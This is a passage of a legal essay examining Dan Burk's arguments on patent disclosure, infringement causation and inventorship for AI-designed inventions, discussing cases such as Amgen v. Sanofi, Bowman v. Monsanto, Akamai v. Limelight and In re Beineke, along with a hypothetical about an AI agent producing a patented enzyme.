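Kubin and Goodwin's application also shows how a disclosure can weaken an argument against obviousness. They wrote that readers could obtain the DNA by standard methods from the cloning manual. They then played down the same manual when arguing that the invention was not obvious, and the Federal Circuit would not let them use it for disclosure while discounting it for obviousness. A company that writes "use any standard AI design tool to make variants" in its patent application will have trouble arguing later that the skilled person had no such tool.

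The opacity of the software that proposed a molecule such as DN1 hardly matters, because the applicant can disclose the molecule's structure and a way to make it. Disclosure is harder when the AI system is itself the invention or when others need it to carry out the invention. A trained model consists largely of numerical weights that even its developers can't fully interpret. That alone doesn't bar a patent, because the Federal Circuit held in *Newman v. Quigg* (1989) that inventors need not know how or why their inventions work. But they must enable others to make and use them, and a description of the training may not be enough for someone else to produce an equivalent model.

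Burk borrows two solutions from biotechnology, one of which is public deposit. When inventors in the 1970s and 1980s could not describe a microorganism or a cell line well enough for others to recreate it, they put a sample in a repository and said in the patent where readers could get it. Burk would let applicants deposit a working AI system in the same way, often with its training data, which he regards as a starting material. In some cases the data alone might be enough.

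A deposit gives readers the system itself, so it answers the complaint about opacity about as well as anything could. But it is riskier for the applicant than depositing cells. A laboratory that grows a deposited hybridoma cannot sell the antibody without someone noticing, whereas a company that receives a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing and run them on a private server, where the patent owner may never detect it. Training data may also include medical records or other people's copyrighted work, which the applicant has no right to publish. Depositing the data would also weaken the company's later applications if, as Abbott expects, private data becomes one of the main things that make an invention non-obvious, because every skilled person would then have that data.

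Burk also borrows the product-by-process claim, which defines a product by how it is made. An applicant who cannot say what distinguishes a model's weights could claim "the model produced by" a stated design and training procedure. This avoids having to describe the weights but gives weak protection. Under *In re Thorpe* (1985), examiners judge such a claim by the product, so a new training method does not make an otherwise old or obvious model patentable. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Sandoz* (2009), the Federal Circuit held that only someone who uses the stated process infringes. A rival who changed one required training step could therefore avoid infringement, even with a model that behaves identically. The applicant must also still teach readers how to carry out the process.

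### One deposit, many antibodies

The hybridoma cases also show that depositing one example doesn't settle whether a patent enables a whole class. The inventors in *In re Wands* had deposited one of their cell lines, and nobody disputed that it enabled that line's antibody, but they had claimed a wider class. To decide whether making the rest would take "undue" experimentation, the judges weighed eight factors: the amount of experimentation, the guidance given, the working examples, the nature of the invention, the prior art, the skill of workers in the field, the predictability of the science, and the breadth of the claims. AI affects several of these because a better-equipped worker needs less guidance and can do more experiments.

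Two years after Burk's essay, the Supreme Court treated a broad claim more strictly in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen had made antibodies that block PCSK9, a protein that hinders the body's removal of LDL cholesterol. It disclosed the sequences of 26 of them but claimed every antibody that bound to certain spots on PCSK9 and blocked it, potentially millions. To find the rest, scientists could generate antibodies and test each one, or they could take a known antibody, swap some of its building blocks for similar ones, and test the results. The Court reasoned that an applicant who claims more must enable more. It unanimously held the claims invalid, calling Amgen's two methods "little more than two research assignments."

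The justices allowed that readers may have to do a reasonable amount of testing. Later that year, in *Baxalta v. Genentech*, the Federal Circuit held that *Amgen* had left the *Wands* factors intact. It still invalidated Baxalta's claim to a class of blood-clotting antibodies, although the patent disclosed eleven examples and a routine hybridoma screen, and routine screening had been enough in *Wands*.

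Burk's deposit proposal is therefore safest for a claim to the deposited model itself. Suppose a company deposits a generative model and claims every protein the model can design that binds to a given toxin. Readers could run the model, but if only one design in ten bound to the toxin, they would still have to make and test each design to learn whether it fell within the claim. That looks much like Amgen's first research assignment. A far more accurate model might avoid this problem, since readers could then make the whole class without much testing. But if competitors had such a model before the filing date, the proteins would probably be obvious.

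The repository Burk had in mind does not appear to exist for AI models. The Budapest Treaty of 1977, which lets one deposit serve for patent applications in many countries, covers microorganisms, and the American deposit rules cover biological material that can replicate itself directly or indirectly. In a 2020 issues paper, the World Intellectual Property Organization asked whether a similar system for algorithms would be useful. The USPTO's list of AI guidance refers applicants to its general disclosure rules for computer-implemented inventions and does not mention depositing models or data. Developers publish model weights on sites such as Hugging Face but can remove them, whereas a repository must keep a patented cell line for at least thirty years.

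## Who is responsible when an AI system infringes, and what does patent law lack?

An AI system may design or make something that another company has already patented. Direct infringement requires no bad intent (lawyers call this strict liability), so a person can infringe a patent they have never heard of.

Burk rejects a dilemma that some writers on AI see here. If the system acts by itself, the machine seems to be the infringer. If the law instead blames the people who use it, they may owe damages for something they neither chose nor could have predicted. Burk answers that judges have already dealt with a soybean, an invention that also seemed to infringe by itself.

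### The farmer and the soybeans

Monsanto modified soybeans to survive glyphosate, the active ingredient in its weedkiller Roundup, and patented the seed. Farmers who bought it agreed to plant it for only one season. They could eat or sell the harvest but not replant it, because a single seed can grow into a plant with dozens of beans that carry the same trait.

Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, kept to those terms for his first crop each year. His second crop, planted late, was riskier, and he did not want to pay Monsanto's price for the seed. So he bought soybeans from a grain elevator, a business that buys local harvests and sells them for food and animal feed. Most of his neighbours grew Monsanto's variety, so he expected many of the beans to carry the trait. He planted them, sprayed the field with glyphosate, and saved seed from the plants that survived. He harvested eight crops this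 way. Monsanto sued, and the trial court awarded it $84,456.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Bowman in *Bowman v. Monsanto Co.* (2013). He had relied mainly on patent exhaustion, the rule that a patent owner loses control over a particular article once someone has sold it with permission. He was free to eat the beans, resell them or feed them to his animals, but exhaustion had never given a buyer the right to make new copies. If it did, Monsanto could sell one seed and then face competition from that seed's descendants.

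Bowman also argued that he had not made anything. Soybeans sprout naturally unless people store them with care, he said, so "it was the planted soybean, not Bowman" that copied the invention. Justice Elena Kagan found this "blame-the-bean defense" hard to accept. She wrote that the bean played a part but Bowman controlled the reproduction. He had bought beans that he expected to carry the trait, planted them when he chose, killed the plants that lacked it and kept seed for the next round.

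Burk reads this as a ruling about causation, though he admits that the justices did not put it that way. He doesn't mention that Kagan quotes a dictionary that defines "make" as "cause to exist, occur, or appear", which supports his reading. He then applies the ruling to AI. He argues that people train these systems, supply their electricity and switch them on, so people still cause the output even when it is surprising.

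Burk goes too far when he says *Bowman* demonstrates that a person can infringe without intending to or knowing it. Strict liability does mean that, but Bowman did not infringe unwittingly, since he expected to get patented beans and used weedkiller to make sure of it. The U.S. Supreme Court also limited its ruling to his situation and declined to say how exhaustion would apply if an article copied itself outside the buyer's control. A person whose AI system unexpectedly produces a patented molecule has less in common with Bowman than Burk suggests.

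Burk doubts that unwitting infringement will cause much trouble. Patent owners probably won't notice or care until it becomes widespread or commercial. Several scholars have suggested that the statute already contains a knowledge requirement, or that judges could add one to avoid injustice. People can also infringe by accident with a centrifuge or a soldering iron, and users of AI will have to check for existing patents as other innovators do.

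That advice is practical for a company that uses AI to develop one product, since it can search for patents on that product before selling it. It is harder to follow if a company's system makes thousands of different things and nobody reviews them first. A knowledge requirement would protect such a company, but it would also give it a reason not to search for patents.

### Looking past the machine

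Burk also argues more generally against treating a machine as either inventor or infringer. Factory robots, like the self-assembling crops of his title, can seem to work by themselves, but Burk attributes this impression to a "fallacy of framing". Observers look only at the factory floor and leave out the people who designed, programmed and scheduled the robots elsewhere or earlier. A screwdriver would also look autonomous if an observer ignored the hand holding it. People have always used tools to make other tools, and Burk sees AI as the latest example.

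This is a good reason not to blame the machine, but it doesn't identify who is responsible. A carmaker usually owns its robots, employs the people who program them and sells the cars, so the people and activities behind the robots can be traced to one company. An AI system may involve a developer, a company that hosts the system and a customer who has never met either. Burk's own list of the people behind an AI includes whoever makes sure it is plugged in. Nobody thinks that person infringes a patent when the machine makes a patented molecule, although the machine would have made nothing without them. Judges need a way to decide which contributions make someone liable.

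### The missing test

Burk concedes that patent law lacks a doctrine of proximate cause. In one of his examples, someone gives Bowman patented seeds, and the wind blows them into his field, where they take root without his planting them. Bowman is still a cause in fact, because the plants would not be there if he had refused the gift, but he may no longer be the proximate cause.

Other fields of law have had tests for this for centuries, but the tests are not very clear. Landers (2019), in *Proximate Cause and Patent Law*, describes proximate cause as a policy judgment that not every factual cause of an injury should have legal consequences. She cites a study in which 85 percent of actual and potential jurors could not understand a standard instruction on it. She agrees with Burk that patent lawyers have neglected the subject.

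Landers mainly asks how far a patent owner's losses follow from an infringement that has already occurred, whereas Burk needs a theory of causation that connects a person's conduct to the infringing act. In *WesternGeco v. ION* (2018), for example, a company had supplied parts from the United States for infringing equipment used to search for oil under the sea. The patent owner lost ten contracts for work abroad and won damages for the lost profits. The Supreme Court mentioned proximate cause as a possible limit on such awards but gave no guidance on applying it. Landers would use it to exclude the foreign losses.

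Landers's choice of test may still be useful there. She thinks a directness test, which excludes harms that are "too remote", suits patent cases better than a foreseeability test borrowed from accident law. The choice could matter a great deal for AI, because a defendant could always say that an emergent output was unforeseeable, which is why people call it emergent. Under a directness test, it would matter less that the output was a surprise than whether somebody else's decision came between the defendant's act and the harm.

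Karshtedt (2017), in *Causal Responsibility and Patent Infringement*, comes closer to Burk's problem. He discusses method patents, which cover a series of steps rather than an object. A customer who operates a device as intended may perform those steps and be strictly liable, while the manufacturer who designed it to work that way is liable only if the patent owner proves fault. Karshtedt thinks this is backwards and blames judges' habit of holding whoever physically performs an act responsible. He would borrow the criminal and tort law principle that people are responsible for the acts they cause others to perform.

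The same habit produces "divided infringement", where several parties each perform some of the steps. In *Akamai v. Limelight*, the patent covered a way of delivering web content. Limelight performed most of the steps, and its customers did the rest, including tagging the files they wanted delivered. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that nobody can be liable for inducing infringement (deliberately encouraging someone else to infringe) unless someone has directly infringed. But in 2015 the Federal Circuit held Limelight liable for direct infringement. It held that a company is responsible for steps other people perform if it directs or controls their performance, or if it is in a joint enterprise with them. Limelight had required customers to perform their steps to use its service, and had determined how they performed them. Karshtedt thinks that outcome depended on the facts of the case and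 sees no general solution yet.

### An imagined case: who made the enzyme?

A hypothetical case shows where the gap would matter. A developer trains a general-purpose AI agent and rents out access to it. An operator connects the agent to an automated laboratory. A user, a small detergent company, asks for ten grams of an enzyme that removes protein stains in cold water. The agent designs one, has the laboratory make it and arranges delivery. The user pays the operator and tries the enzyme in a detergent. A rival has already patented that enzyme, but nobody at the three companies knows this, and no employee of the operator ever looked at the order.

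After *Bowman*, the companies are unlikely to succeed by arguing that the agent made the enzyme by itself. The patent owner also doesn't need to prove who made it, because strict liability covers use and sale too. The user infringed by using the enzyme, and the operator infringed by selling it.

Suppose instead that the agent makes the enzyme in a trial run nobody requested, and the enzyme is left in a freezer. Making it is then the only possible infringement. The operator owns the machines that assembled the molecule, but the developer's model chose the structure. Bowman did everything himself, so the justices never had to divide responsibility for making the patented item among several people.

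A foreseeability test might not settle this, because the answer depends on how broadly a judge describes what happened. The operator could have foreseen that a laboratory making new molecules every day would eventually make a patented one, but not that it would make this enzyme. Under a directness test, the operator has less of an excuse, since no other person made a decision after it started the machines and before the enzyme appeared.

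The developer is harder to hold liable in either version, because it neither made nor sold any enzyme. The patent owner would have to prove inducement, which requires showing that the developer knew the acts it encouraged infringed a patent, or deliberately avoided finding out, as Ferrall and Punak explain in *The Complicated Relationship Between Multiple Party Patent Infringement Liability and Common Law*. Even Karshtedt's principle might not apply to this developer, because Karshtedt is chiefly concerned with devices whose only intended use leads a passive customer to perform patented steps, and a general-purpose agent has many other uses.

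In *Palsgraf, Principles of Tort Law*, Dratler explores an economic test for intellectual property cases that places responsibility on whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. That might be the operator, if it can check each molecule against existing patents before making it, or the developer, who could build the check into the agent once for every customer. A court that chose this test could therefore hold the developer responsible when a court that looked for whoever physically carried out the infringement would not.

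A method patent would produce an odder result. Suppose a claim covers designing an enzyme by computer, making it, testing it in detergent and using the results to redesign it. The developer's servers design the enzyme, the operator makes it and the user tests it. If the operator's contract requires the user to return test results in a set format to get the next batch, the operator may be responsible for the user's step under *Akamai*. The patent owner would still have to show that the operator is responsible for the developer's steps. If the three companies act independently, none infringes. The patent owner then loses even though all three are easy to find, so human remoteness, which Burk stresses, is not the only difficulty.

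### Inventing without causing

Burk treats inventors differently from infringers. He writes that both inventorship and infringement may be "questions of causality", and that a person may be so far removed from a machine's output that there is "no inventor or infringer". On the next page, he says the law of invention has never required physical causation, and that a human who recognises the invention will always count as its inventor. These two views about inventors contradict each other. The second is his considered position, because he supports it with the rule on simultaneous conception and reduction to practice.

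The people Burk tells readers to look for behind the machine may have nothing to do with inventorship if he is right. If the agent's trial run had produced a new compound, and a technician at an outside testing firm had been the first to understand what it was, Burk's rule would make the technician the inventor, even though the technician had no part in producing it. But if the compound fell within someone else's patent, a court asking who made it would look to the operator.

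The law may be justified in using different tests for inventors and infringers. An inventor gets a patent in exchange for telling the public how to make something, and that explanation benefits the public no matter who caused the first sample to exist. An infringer takes away sales, so it matters who produced the goods. Burk doesn't make this argument and relies instead on existing doctrine. Motomura (2025) is more critical of that doctrine. In *The Inventorship Fallacy*, she argues that patent law applies the word "inventor" even where no innovation has taken place, which makes the rules on inventorship incoherent.

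Burk softened "never" in his other essay on the subject, *Causation and Conception in American Inventorship*, where he wrote that American law has "almost entirely" disregarded causation, with very few exceptions, some of them surprising. He argued that even with these exceptions, existing law leaves no room for mechanical inventors. Burk died in February 2024 (Parrish 2025, *Remembering Professor Dan L. Burk*).

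Derivation disputes involve one kind of causation. Seymore describes them as cases in which a named inventor allegedly got the invention from its true inventor. A judge must then determine where the idea came from, and it is no defence that the named inventor understood it perfectly.

Plant patents provide a clearer exception. In 1980 Walter Beineke noticed two white oaks with superior genetic traits in the yard of a private house. Both were more than 100 years old, according to LexPlug's *In re Beineke*. He recognised their value and reproduced them asexually, without seed, to produce genetically identical trees. Earlier decisions had mentioned only recognition and asexual reproduction as requirements, as Noonan (2012) recounts. The Federal Circuit nevertheless refused him a patent in 2012 because he had not helped create the original trees. The Patent Office, which had won the case, later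 admitted that the ruling conflicted with earlier plant cases, according to JD Supra.

If judges applied *Beineke* to AI, the technician in the example would get no patent. They might not apply it, because plant patents come under a separate section of the statute, and the ruling also reflects a wish to keep products of nature free for everyone. A compound from an automated laboratory is hardly a product of nature. The plant rules even contain an exception that supports Burk's argument, since a person who discovers a chance seedling in cultivated ground can patent it without having bred it. An unexpected molecule in a working laboratory looks more like that seedling than like the old oaks in *Beineke*, which were found in a yard.

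Blaszczyk rejects machine inventors, as Burk does, but gives causation the opposite role. In his account, a patent is justified only if the inventor deserves it, which requires a causal link between inventor and invention. He sees the conception requirement as ensuring this link. This challenges Burk's "always". The technician fully understood the compound but did nothing to bring it about, so if conception is meant to guarantee a causal link, recognition alone should not be enough.

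Germany's highest civil court moved towards a causal test in June 2024, in one of Stephen Thaler's cases. Blaszczyk reports that the court held that every invention involves some human preparation or influence, and that a person who significantly influenced the result can be the inventor, even if the AI contributed more and the person had no part in the conception. Blaszczyk regrets that the court did not require a part in the conception. In the example, the German test favours whoever set up the laboratory and directed the agent, even if that person never understood the compound, while Burk's rule favours the technician.
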